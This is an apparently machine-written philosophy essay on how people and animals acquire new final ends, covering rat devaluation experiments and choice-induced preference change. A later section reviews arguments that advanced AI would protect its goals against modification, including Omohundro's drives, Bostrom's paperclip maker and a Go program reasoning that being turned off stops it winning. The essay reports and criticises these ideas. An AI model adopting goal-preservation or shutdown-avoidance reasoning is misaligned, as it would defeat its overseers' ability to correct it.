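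Callard thinks the usual accounts face a dilemma. If Priya's new value follows from values she already has, she hasn't really gained a new one, but if it doesn't, she seems to have no reason to acquire it. Callard's solution is that Priya acts on a "proleptic" reason, which has two parts. One is what Priya wants now, the chocolate and a good mark. The other is the value of the music, which she can't yet fully appreciate. She knows her present reasons are inadequate and expects to have a better one later. Callard contrasts this with ambition, in which a person already knows well enough what she wants. Schmidtz's scholar was ambitious in this sense when he took up writing to get a job.

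A critic can ask how a value that Priya doesn't yet appreciate could give her a reason now. If she never comes to love music, she may have been working towards nothing. If she does come to love it, her later approval is weak evidence that she was right, since a person who joins a cult may also come to approve of having joined. Callard can say that Priya already has some evidence, because she has enjoyed a few bars and trusts a teacher who plainly hears more than she does. That is a reasonable ground for trying, but Priya can appreciate it now, so it is less clear that she needs a special kind of reason that depends on what she will later come to value.

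Working towards a value also takes more than deciding to have it. Justin White's "Backsliding and Bad Faith", in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023), discusses Samantha, who resolves to stop apologising when she has done nothing wrong but does it again the next time a conversation turns tense. White thinks she has changed in one respect, because she now thinks of herself differently and is disappointed by what she did. But tense conversations still look to her like occasions for apology. He distinguishes her from someone who says "that's not who I really am" with no intention of changing. Samantha's case is a difficulty for Chang's view that people see a reason once they have willed it. Samantha may well see a reason to stand her ground, but she still sees the old reason to apologise.

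### Whether the music student gained a new end

Suppose that, ten years later, Priya spends her evenings listening to Bach. She has no teacher to please and no longer likes chocolate, so none of her original reasons for listening remain, and music looks like a new final end. Someone who thinks that people only recombine goods they already value will disagree. Finnis could say that aesthetic experience was always a good for her and that she has found a new way to take part in it. In Dietrich and List's model, her weighing relation may already have ranked Bach's music highly, and the class only made the music's qualities start to motivate her.

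These descriptions are hard to refute because the critic can make the old good as general as they like. Priya may have loved roses and sunsets at eighteen, but that doesn't explain why she now listens to the same fugue four times in an evening. If a love of beauty can include anything she might have come to love, we learn very little about her from it. Counting every new object as a new end would be just as unhelpful, because a man who tried noodles for the first time would then have acquired a new end.

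A better test is whether the new concern can still guide a choice when it conflicts with the goods that supposedly explain it. Priya may choose a harsh old recording over a prettier one because it brings out the structure of the piece, even though she enjoys it less. She couldn't have explained that choice at eighteen. She has then gained from music a standard that her earlier love of pleasant sounds did not contain. A commitment to Harry can pass the same test if you would go on looking after him even without the companionship. Raz's choice between eligible options needn't pass it, since Nadia already cared about both music and law.

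Hume's huntsman also passes, though he never set out to care about catching birds. Priya has a better claim to have chosen her new end because she worked for years to acquire it, even though she could not have said at first exactly what she was working for.

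## 1981 to 2026: experiments on how needs and choices become goals

Priya's love of Bach took ten years to grow, but most experiments on how wants change last from an hour to a few weeks. They deal with small wants, such as a rat's desire for sugar water or a student's preference for one holiday over another. They can still help answer two questions that philosophers have mostly argued about using invented cases: whether a need gives an animal a goal directly, and whether choosing something makes a person want it more.

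### Whether a rat is working for the food

A hungry rat that presses a lever and receives food may be pressing it to get the food, or it may be acting out of habit, with the sight of the lever triggering a movement that food has followed in the past. The rat behaves the same way in both cases as long as it likes the food. To tell these apart, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, made the food unpleasant.

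Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a different food for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. They created the aversion by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill after they had eaten (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Both groups then went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything. If it had still delivered food, the rats might have pressed less just because each press had an unpleasant result.

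In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Apparently the rats had learned which food the lever produced and pressed less because they no longer wanted it. This is better evidence of a goal than persistence, which a marble also shows when it keeps returning to the bottom of a bowl.

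Psychologists now call this procedure outcome devaluation and use it to tell goal-directed actions from habits. In 2026, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reported a milder version, in which mice could fill up on a flavoured liquid food for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned by pressing than after filling up on another flavour. With enough practice, though, an action can become a habit, which *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* defines as behaviour an animal performs more automatically, without the goal in mind.

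### Learning what a need calls for

In 1992 Bernard Balleine found that a change in hunger affects how much a rat works for a food only if the rat has already eaten that food in the new state. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then let some of them eat freely before a test in which the lever produced nothing. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones unless they had eaten the pellets on a full stomach before training. Similarly, rats that were trained when well fed and then made hungry pressed no more than before unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

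Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues call this incentive learning. On their account, an animal learns what a food or drink is worth to it in a given state by consuming it in that state. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) tested the idea with 32 rats and two flavoured drinks. Some rats first tasted the drink when they were thirsty and others when they were not. All of them then learned to press a lever for it while thirsty. Before the final test, in which the lever produced nothing, half the rats could drink as much water as they liked. The table gives each group's presses in that test as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

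| First tasted the drink when | Tested when | Presses compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the third row were no longer thirsty, but they had never had the drink when not thirsty, and they kept working for it. They even seem keener than the thirsty rats, though that difference was not statistically reliable. The groups were small, so the exact percentages matter less than the low figure in the last row, which differed reliably from the rest.

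Lopez and his colleagues trained more rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another, to check whether tasting the drink without being thirsty had only made the rats in the last row less active. They began with 36 rats and dropped 12 that never learned to pull the chain. Each rat had tasted one drink when thirsty and the other when not. Once their thirst was gone, the rats worked less for the drink they had tasted when not thirsty than for the other, so the earlier taste had changed how much they wanted that particular drink. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* later reported incentive learning in mice after an increase in hunger, again with small groups of 5 to 11.

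As with the sailor who had scurvy, a need doesn't become a goal until the animal connects the need with something that would meet it. This is close to what Millgram called practical induction, because the rat learns from experience what is worth having. But it learns only how much a particular drink is worth when it is thirsty. It doesn't learn to be thirsty, or to find a drink more rewarding when thirsty.

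Illness can work in the same way. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats made ill once after drinking sugar water didn't press less for it until they had tasted it again. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retells a similar experience of Dickinson's. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He began to feel queasy only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he tasted some.

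Robert Rescorla found an exception in rats that also fell ill once after eating or drinking one of two rewards. They worked less for that reward without tasting it again. Balleine and his colleagues suspected that this had to do with how close the action was to the reward. In their own earlier studies, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food, and a change in hunger affected the flap-pushing directly. Rescorla's apparatus had no flap, so his rats' action was closer to the reward than lever-pressing was in those studies.

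They tested this on 16 thirsty rats. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get a drink, and half did the reverse. After a single session with sugar water, eight rats immediately got an injection that made them ill. The other eight got it six hours later, too late to develop an aversion to the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action too. An illness or a need can therefore directly affect the last step towards a reward, while the earlier steps seem to depend more on what the animal remembers of the reward's value.

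### The salt lever

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) found a much more dramatic change that needed no such experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, they trained 12 rats with levers that came out of the wall. Whenever one lever appeared, a tube delivered salt water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats didn't have to do anything to get the liquids. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever, sometimes staying pressed against the opposite wall.

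After at least 50 pairings of lever and liquid, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that create a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day the salt lever came out without salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the lever that signalled nothing. Several days later, when their salt levels were normal again, their dislike of the salt lever partly returned, though they had not tasted the strong salt water since the day of the test.

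Robinson and Berridge describe this with a model in which a cue's attraction depends on its learned value and the animal's present state. If we leave out a term for later events, the attraction is roughly *r* + log *κ*, where *r* is the learned value and *κ* represents the state of the body and brain. In the rat's normal state *κ* is 1, and since log 1 is 0, the lever is as repulsive as the rat has learned to find it. If *r* is −2 and a shortage of salt raises *κ* to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the lever's attraction rises to about +1. The formula describes the reversal, but it doesn't explain why *κ* has to rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever.

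Dickinson and Balleine had allowed for something like this in 1994, in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*. They held that needs directly affect an animal's response to a cue, but affect what it does to obtain an outcome only through what it has learned about that outcome's value. Robinson and Berridge similarly think the lever brought back a memory of the salty taste itself, which the rat's brain could value afresh. A rat deciding whether to work for salt relies instead on its memory of how good salt was, and salt had only ever tasted disgusting.

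The LessWrong post suggests that timing matters more than the difference between cues and actions. The salt lever appeared eight seconds before the salt, whereas a rat that presses a lever for a drink still has to walk over and get it. The experiments with levers and chains support this, because they varied how close an action was to the reward while keeping the kinds of action the same. But nearby cues may also have more control over an action just before a reward, so these experiments don't fully separate the two explanations.

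Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) says that, to its authors' knowledge, no other food can be either a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. Animals can die from a lack of salt, so natural selection may have given them a ready-made response to its taste. It would therefore be risky to infer from salt that a person who needed vitamin C would suddenly find lemons attractive.

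In Freud's terms for drives, the salt lever became a new object of an existing appetite. It is less clear that the rats had a new goal. During training, the salt had arrived whether or not they touched the lever, so they had no reason to think that gnawing it would produce any. The lever attracted them, but there may be no good answer to whether they were after the lever or the salt, just as there may be none about what the frog is after.

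### Liking what one has chosen

Psychologists have studied how choosing affects what people want. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked 225 women students to rate household articles such as toasters, and then let each of them choose one of two to keep. When they rated the articles again, they tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that psychologists have commonly explained this by cognitive dissonance. On this account, turning down something one likes about as much as the thing one chose is uncomfortable, and a person can relieve the discomfort by coming to like her choice more.

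If this is right, choosing Harvard might have helped make Raiffa give more weight to research, which then seemed to justify the choice. One would have expected him to care about research first and choose Harvard for that reason.

In 2010, however, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that Brehm's method could produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose that Maria rates Crete and Madeira 5 out of 10 each as places for a holiday, but her ratings are rough, and her real liking for each island is equally likely to be 4 or 6. Half the time, she likes the islands equally. The other half, she likes one 2 points more and chooses it. If the errors in her second ratings average out, the chosen island will be 2 points ahead in half the cases and level in the rest, an average gap of 1 point. The gap has grown from zero although she likes both islands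 as much as before, because her choice revealed a difference that her first ratings missed.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi replied that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though it holds under narrower conditions. Maria's case still shows that the method can mislead, because it doesn't depend on a general proof, but it doesn't show how often the method has misled researchers.

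One remedy is to have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. Their choice can't have caused any change between the two ratings, so that change gives a baseline for the first group. In 2013, Izuma and Murayama reviewed studies that made such corrections in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, and complained that researchers were still publishing results from the uncorrected method.

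Another remedy is to use a choice that can't reveal a preference. Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people choose between options that supposedly appeared on a screen too briefly to notice, but the screen showed only dummy items. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people then gave higher ratings to whatever they believed they had chosen. Ratings didn't rise when people believed a computer had made the choice. Existing preferences could not have guided a choice between dummy items, so the belief that they had chosen seems to have been enough to raise people's ratings.

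*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined the results of studies designed to avoid Chen and Risen's problem and found that choosing does change preferences. But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) found no such effect in a large, preregistered online experiment on risky choices. One guess, which neither result can settle, is that the effect may depend on what people are choosing between. A person can judge a gamble by its prizes and odds, whereas her opinion of Crete is vague enough to change.

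The change may also be short-lived. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an old study by Elaine Walster of people choosing between jobs. Four minutes after choosing, their ratings had shifted back towards the job they had turned down, as if they regretted the decision. After fifteen minutes they favoured the job they had chosen, and after ninety their ratings were back where they started. In another study, people's higher opinion of books they had chosen held steady for half an hour. The Raiffas waited a week, long enough for an effect like Walster's to disappear.

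Some brain-imaging evidence suggests that the change happens while people are still deciding, rather than after they choose. Maria may compare the islands more carefully than she did when she rated them, remember that she hates long drives, and think less of Crete before she chooses. She would then have changed her weights by deliberating, much as Helen did. This can't explain Sharot's result, because the people in that study had nothing to compare.

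### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson and his colleagues found in 2005 that people can be wrong even about what they have chosen. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in a few cases they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people missed most of these swaps and explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. These explanations did not differ measurably in certainty, specificity or emotion from the ones they gave for their real choices.

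Johansson and his colleagues called this choice blindness. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams, chose one, and were asked to taste it again and explain their choice. The jars had an opening at each end and a different jam in each half, so the experimenters could turn a jar over and serve the jam the shopper had rejected.

The swaps can affect later choices. When Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose between the same faces again, those who had missed a swap became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. This is a good answer to Chen and Risen, because if the first choice had only revealed what people already liked, they should have tended to choose the same face again. Instead, their preferences moved towards the face they had liked less, apparently because they believed they had chosen it.

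This makes it harder to trust what people say about their ends. Helen said that she had only ever wanted quiet mornings, but she might have explained a move to the village just as fluently. People's reasons may still guide some of their choices. The participants in these experiments had only a few seconds to compare strangers' faces and nothing to lose if they chose badly. A swap would be easier to notice if the face were familiar and the choice mattered, as it would be for a mother handed the wrong baby.

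### Telling a new end from an old habit

In all these experiments, existing wants became attached to new things or changed in strength. A thirsty rat learned how much it wanted a particular drink. Maria already wanted a holiday, and came to like one island slightly more than another. The rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever once they had enough salt, so they never came to want it independently of their need for salt. None of the experimenters tested whether a new want could outlast the want it grew from, as Allport thought a banker's longing for the sea could outlast his need to earn a living.

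However, Priya's listening doesn't count as a new final end just because it continues. She has in effect been through a devaluation test, since she still listens to Bach although she no longer wants the chocolate. When a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, psychologists call this a habit, rather than concluding that the rat now values pressing the lever for its own sake. Priya must therefore do something that the rat doesn't.

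The difference should appear when listening stops giving her good music. If she has only a habit, she will keep playing the same recording every evening even after it is badly scratched, but if she listens for the sake of the music, she will look for a better copy, or go without for a week to save up for a concert. An experimenter could study this by paying beginners to learn the piano for a year and then ending the payments. Some would probably go on playing. The experimenter could then let the piano in the building go out of tune and see which of them would cross town to use a better one.

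A critic could still say, as with Priya, that the players who crossed town had only found a new way to satisfy a desire they had always had, such as the desire to be good at something. The experiment could provide evidence against this if some of them kept playing after they stopped improving, or turned down an easier instrument that they would soon have played better.

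## 2008 to 2026: artificial agents with fixed or revisable final goals

Someone who builds an artificial agent can sometimes write its goal into the program, whereas nobody can look inside a pianist and see why she is playing. Since 2008, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether such an agent would ever have a reason to change its goal. Many think it almost never would, however intelligent it became.

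### Why an agent would keep its goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect their goals. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it to enjoy burning them. The agent has good reason to stop the arsonist, because its altered self would destroy its book collection, a terrible outcome by its present standards. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers counteract them. They aren't drives in the way hunger is. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares them to filling in a tax return, which people do because it helps them get other things they want.

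The argument, which Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the finality argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent judges every option, including the option of changing its final goal, by the final goal it has now.
2. If it still has that goal later, it is more likely to go on working for it.
3. So changing the goal would usually serve the present goal badly.
4. So a rational agent will usually keep its final goal.

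Bostrom's standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and none if it switches. It doesn't switch, because it judges both options only by the number of paperclips and gives no weight to the forests it would save. A father would probably refuse a pill that stopped him caring about his daughter for much the same reason. Even if he might be happier afterwards, he makes the decision while he still cares about her.

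Bostrom lists several exceptions to the claim that an agent will usually try to keep its final goals. An agent may make keeping its word a final goal because other agents who can see that goal will trust it. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also drop part of a goal if that part takes up memory and rarely affects what it does. Omohundro gives a more extreme case, in which an agent's only goal is to spend as long as possible with a goal that scores every outcome as zero. The agent can succeed only by giving up its present goal, after which it has no reason to do anything.

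The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) adds a case of blackmail in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to make preserving ecosystems its goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain. The paperclip maker obeys, because that leads to more paperclips.

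The blackmail case also shows that a shorter version of the argument that Totschnig describes is too strong. That version repeats the regress argument that only a higher goal could justify changing the final goal, and there is no higher goal. In the blackmail case, the goal of making paperclips itself justifies the change. The longer version survives, but it is a prediction about what usually serves a goal, and it applies only to agents that have a definite goal and care about the future. An agent that wants only to be warm tonight has no reason to protect that goal for tomorrow.

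### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

Bostrom combines the finality argument with his orthogonality thesis, a separate claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant planner's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

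The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, whereas the finality argument is about what an agent will do with the goal it has. Either could be true without the other. An AI might start with any goal and later revise it. Alternatively, only a few goals might be compatible with great intelligence, and every agent that has one of them might keep it permanently.

The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view that reason alone can't motivate anyone, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs could motivate an agent without any desire, the agent might have desires strong enough to override them. And even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, an agent could be superb at planning and still be unable to grasp them. These replies make the thesis easier to defend but also limit what it shows. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality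 theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for moving from the claim that a hostile AI is possible to the impression that one is likely.

Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit to show that a strange goal needn't make an agent less intelligent. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will fall on a Tuesday. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) replies with Sharon Street's version of the case. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen argues that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week, which is bad planning by Bostrom's own account.

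Consistency over time excludes some strange goals, but not every terrible one. Petersen seems right about Hortense, but the paperclip maker doesn't have her problem, because its goal is the same every day. He mentions a similar example from Allan Gibbard, a thoroughly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

### Totschnig: understanding the goal differently

Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it can find its own way, although it can't choose whether to drive. Totschnig thinks this is a weak sense of the word. In Kant's sense, an autonomous agent gives itself the law, for example by deciding to devote itself to knowledge or justice. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world could be autonomous in this stronger sense, though he doesn't claim that anyone could build one yet.

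People sometimes change the direction of their lives, as when a woman gives up a political cause for her family, which raises the question of why a machine couldn't do the same. Defenders of the finality argument answer that evolution gave people a jumble of instincts and social influences, so the woman never had a truly final goal. Totschnig thinks this is probably true of some people but not all. His main objection is that the argument treats an agent's beliefs and its final goal as separate. He thinks an agent's beliefs affect both how it interprets its goal and whether it considers the goal valid.

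He takes his example about meaning from Petersen, who asks what would count as a paperclip. Staples might count, or clips too small or flimsy to hold paper, or clips in a computer simulation. More seriously, the AI has to decide whether an object is still a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the AI has a reason to leave some people and paper alone.

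Bostrom allows that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to restate its old goal in new terms. He could call this translation rather than revision, which is plausible when the old goal determines the right translation. A man who wants a glass of water still wants the same thing after he learns that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. But the AI's original goal may not determine whether useless clips count as paperclips. The AI can't decide by asking which answer would lead to more paperclips, because the number of paperclips depends on the answer, so the finality argument doesn't help it decide. It has to make its goal more definite, as Helen did when she worked out what a good retirement would be. Even so, it would still be making paperclips of some kind, and no reasonable definition of a paperclip would change its goal to justice.

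The claim about validity could allow bigger changes. The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven, and which then discovers that there are no souls, so it can't go on as before. But Hume already accepted that a passion can rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, and Tegmark's machine still has no reason to adopt any particular new goal.

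Totschnig thinks values can supply one. Dennis (2020) explains in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, that by values Totschnig means higher standards that give goals their authority. An intelligent agent might discover such values as facts, find that they are part of being intelligent, or develop them for itself. A defender of the finality argument will say that either these values were already the agent's real final goal or the agent had no reason to adopt them. To answer this, Totschnig needs a standard that can guide an agent without being one of its goals, as coherence was supposed to guide Helen.

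Dennis, a computer scientist, is less troubled by a fixed final goal. She describes a system whose final goal is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips until there are enough, and then chooses something else that people need. Totschnig would probably say it isn't fully autonomous, but Dennis points out that most people watching it would say it was. Aquinas similarly thought that human beings are free to choose among many goods while always wanting happiness.

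Dennis also argues that a rational agent might change its goal. Any model of the world is simpler than the world itself, so an agent may do something that alters its goal without foreseeing it. Real systems also have limited time and may settle for an action that is good enough. Some have goals that they either achieve or don't, such as making enough paperclips, rather than a quantity to maximize. These are good reasons not to rely on an AI's goal staying the same, but an agent that changes its goal by accident hasn't judged it. Dennis thinks some systems might also change their goals deliberately, but she doesn't describe one that does so because it has judged the goal inadequate.

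### Reflecting on whether to win at Go

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon argue that Bostrom and others use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. But when these writers warn that an AI could outwit humanity, they imagine general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let her win because he sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

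Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a much stronger Go-playing program. On the usual view, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Yet it apparently couldn't conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They think this limit is arbitrary. If a program can think broadly enough to consider robbing a bank, they see no reason it couldn't also ask whether winning is worth so much trouble.

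Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent program could consider anything that people can, but its intelligence would also help it avoid false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better when it doesn't affect the number of wins. If "better" means something else, such as "more in keeping with the Ten Commandments", the program may agree that keeping the promise is better and not care. So it could reflect on its goal as much as it liked and still keep that goal.

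This shows that reflection needn't lead to revision, but not that the program could only ever judge goals by how many games they help it win. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maker couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been just to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. The same reply would let us say that hoarding was never Scrooge's final end. If any change of goal proves that the old goal wasn't final, then nothing an agent does could count against the theory. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind.

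Häggström allows that he would be wrong if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes it act on them. He is sceptical, but doesn't rule this out. He also reports Stuart Armstrong's suggestion of picturing an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If all three of Häggström's conditions hold, it can end only at the goal that morality prescribes. There may also be a moderate number of possible endpoints, or the path may never end. Nobody has shown which of these possibilities is right, but agents might revise their goals a great deal without ever coming to agree.

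### Petersen: many simple rewards, one complex goal

Petersen applies the regress argument to machines that learn from feedback, because feedback depends on a standard. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen by playing against itself, but it will give up the queen whenever this helps it win. Winning is its standard, and playing more chess cannot teach it whether winning is worthwhile. The same is true of reinforcement learning in general, in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it more reward. Bostrom points out that such a system gets better at estimating what will lead to reward, while what determines the reward stays the same.

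One way round this is to give a machine a fixed goal without telling it what the goal is. In Bostrom's example, the machine has to promote whatever values someone has described in a note in a sealed envelope. Suppose it is 60 per cent confident that the note is about planting trees and 40 per cent confident that it is about building houses. If a plan scores 10 for trees and 2 for houses, the machine values it at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.8. As it learns about the person who wrote the note, these percentages change and so does its behaviour. Bostrom says that only its beliefs about the goal have changed. Petersen is willing to describe this as learning a final goal, because people trying to find out what would make them happy seem to be doing something similar.

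Petersen proposes building one complex goal out of many simple ones. If designers want a machine to care about human happiness but reward it only for seeing smiles, it might cover the planet in tiny smiling faces. Petersen would also reward it for laughter, contented sighs, dancing, what people say about how they feel, and certain brain scan results. He would add rules about how the rewards combine, such as a penalty for neglecting one of them for too long. These signals can conflict, since people sometimes laugh cruelly or say they are happy when they aren't. The machine would have to balance them by coherence, and Petersen hopes it would eventually notice that one thing underlies most of them. He calls such an agent "miktotelic", from the Greek for a mixed end.

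The rule for combining the rewards can change which plan the machine chooses. In an invented example, a plan to paint smiles on walls scores 100 for smiles, 0 for laughter and 0 for what people say. A plan to help lonely people meet scores 6, 5 and 7 on the same three measures. If the machine adds up the scores, it paints the walls, by 100 to 18. If it judges each plan by its lowest score, it helps the lonely people, by 5 to 0.

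In this proposal the rewards and rules are fixed, but the complex goal may not be. If the rewards and rules give every possible outcome a definite score, the goal is fixed from the start and the machine only has to discover it. If some outcomes have no definite score, the machine has to make the goal more definite as it goes along. Either way, it could end up pursuing something that isn't specified in any single reward. McDougall and Freud needed this kind of explanation for how a few drives could produce so many human ends.

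Petersen sees two dangers. The first, which he calls "thinkful wishing" by analogy with wishful thinking, is that a machine that can adjust its goal to suit the world may choose a version that is easy to satisfy, as Aesop's fox did. The second is that nobody knows which mixture of rewards would produce the goal the designers want, and with a very powerful machine they might get only one attempt. The machine may also find more than one cause of its signals. Being happy and being good at appearing happy would produce many of the same signals, and behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which of the two the machine has learned to promote.

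### Why assume a fixed goal at all?

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked on the forum LessWrong why so many people assumed that an advanced AI would have a fixed goal. He called the kind of mind they seemed to imagine a "wrapper-mind". It has one final goal that directs all its abilities, and it never uses any of those abilities to reconsider the goal. People don't seem to be like this, yet they are intelligent. The finality argument may explain why a wrapper-mind would remain one, but not why anything would become one.

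Defenders of the assumption can argue that if training always rewards the same thing, an AI system that single-mindedly pursued that thing would do best, so training should push systems towards doing so. Natural selection is a reason for doubt, since it always favoured reproduction and still produced people who use contraception.

Thane Ruthenis gave a different answer later that year in a LessWrong post, "In Defense of Wrapper-Minds". He accepted that an agent's values may begin as separate tendencies, but thought that a reflective agent would tend to unify them. People do this to some extent. Helen reconciled her wishes for quiet, family and teaching, but she still had all three, and she might have to reconcile them again if her grandson moved away. A person with several concerns has a reason to keep them from conflicting, but it is less clear that she has a reason to replace them with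 a single goal, or to make sure she can never reconsider that goal.

### Agents that set their own goals

Some researchers build agents that choose what to practise, much as a toddler spends a morning putting lids on pots. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and their colleagues call these agents autotelic, meaning that they set their own ends. In 2019 they described a simulated robot arm, CURIOUS, that had several kinds of task to choose from and preferred those at which its ability was changing fastest. If there are *N* kinds of task and *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the recent change in its success rate at task *i*, ignoring whether the change is up or down, the chance that it practises task *i* is:

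*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *ε*/*N* + (1 − *ε*) × *L*<sub>*i*</sub> / (the sum of *L* over all tasks)

The number *ε* sets how often it picks at random. Suppose *ε* is 0.4, and the arm's success rate has recently risen by 0.2 at pushing a block and by 0.1 at stacking blocks, but hasn't changed at reaching for something too far away. It then chooses pushing 53 per cent of the time, stacking 33 per cent and the impossible reach 13 per cent. Once it has mastered pushing, its success rate levels off and it spends more time on stacking. If it later gets worse at pushing, it goes back to practising it.

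The arm could choose only among tasks that its designers had given it. In 2020 Colas and his colleagues built IMAGINE, an agent that could make up new ones. It moved about in a simulated room, and a simulated companion described what it had done. It then formed new goals through a very simple form of recombination, swapping words between descriptions. For example, from descriptions of growing an animal and picking up a plant, it could form the goal of growing a plant. It had learned that animals grow when it brings them food or water, and by trying the same things on plants it could learn that they need water.

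A fixed rule produces these agents' particular goals, though the goals themselves can vary. CURIOUS can't evaluate whether getting better at things is worthwhile, and IMAGINE can't choose to stop inventing goals. Language models have greatly widened the range of possible goals, but the rule that produces them is still fixed. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to propose tasks for Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 suggested each new task based on what Voyager had and could already do, and Voyager collected 63 different kinds of item in 160 rounds. The designers had set the overall goal by instructing GPT-4 to help Voyager discover as many different things as possible.

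Schmidtz's Kate also started with a general wish, but she came to care about surgery for its own sake. CURIOUS, by contrast, stops favouring block stacking as soon as it stops improving at it, so its goals are better understood as new objects of one fixed drive than as new final ends. An agent that kept stacking blocks for years after it had nothing left to learn would be a better candidate for having a new final end, though we would first have to rule out habit. On self-maintenance accounts of interests, even that agent would have no interest in stacking, because its survival doesn't depend on it.

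### Whether language models have preferences

Developers train a language model such as GPT-4 to predict text and then adjust it so that people approve of its answers. Nobody writes a final goal into it, so if it has anything like an end of its own, researchers have to find out what it is by questioning the model or watching what it does.

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model's choices were consistent. They gave a version of GPT a series of budgets to divide between two options, in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its choices were more consistent than those of people who did the same tasks. However, its consistency depended on how the choices were worded, which would be odd if the model was relying on settled preferences.

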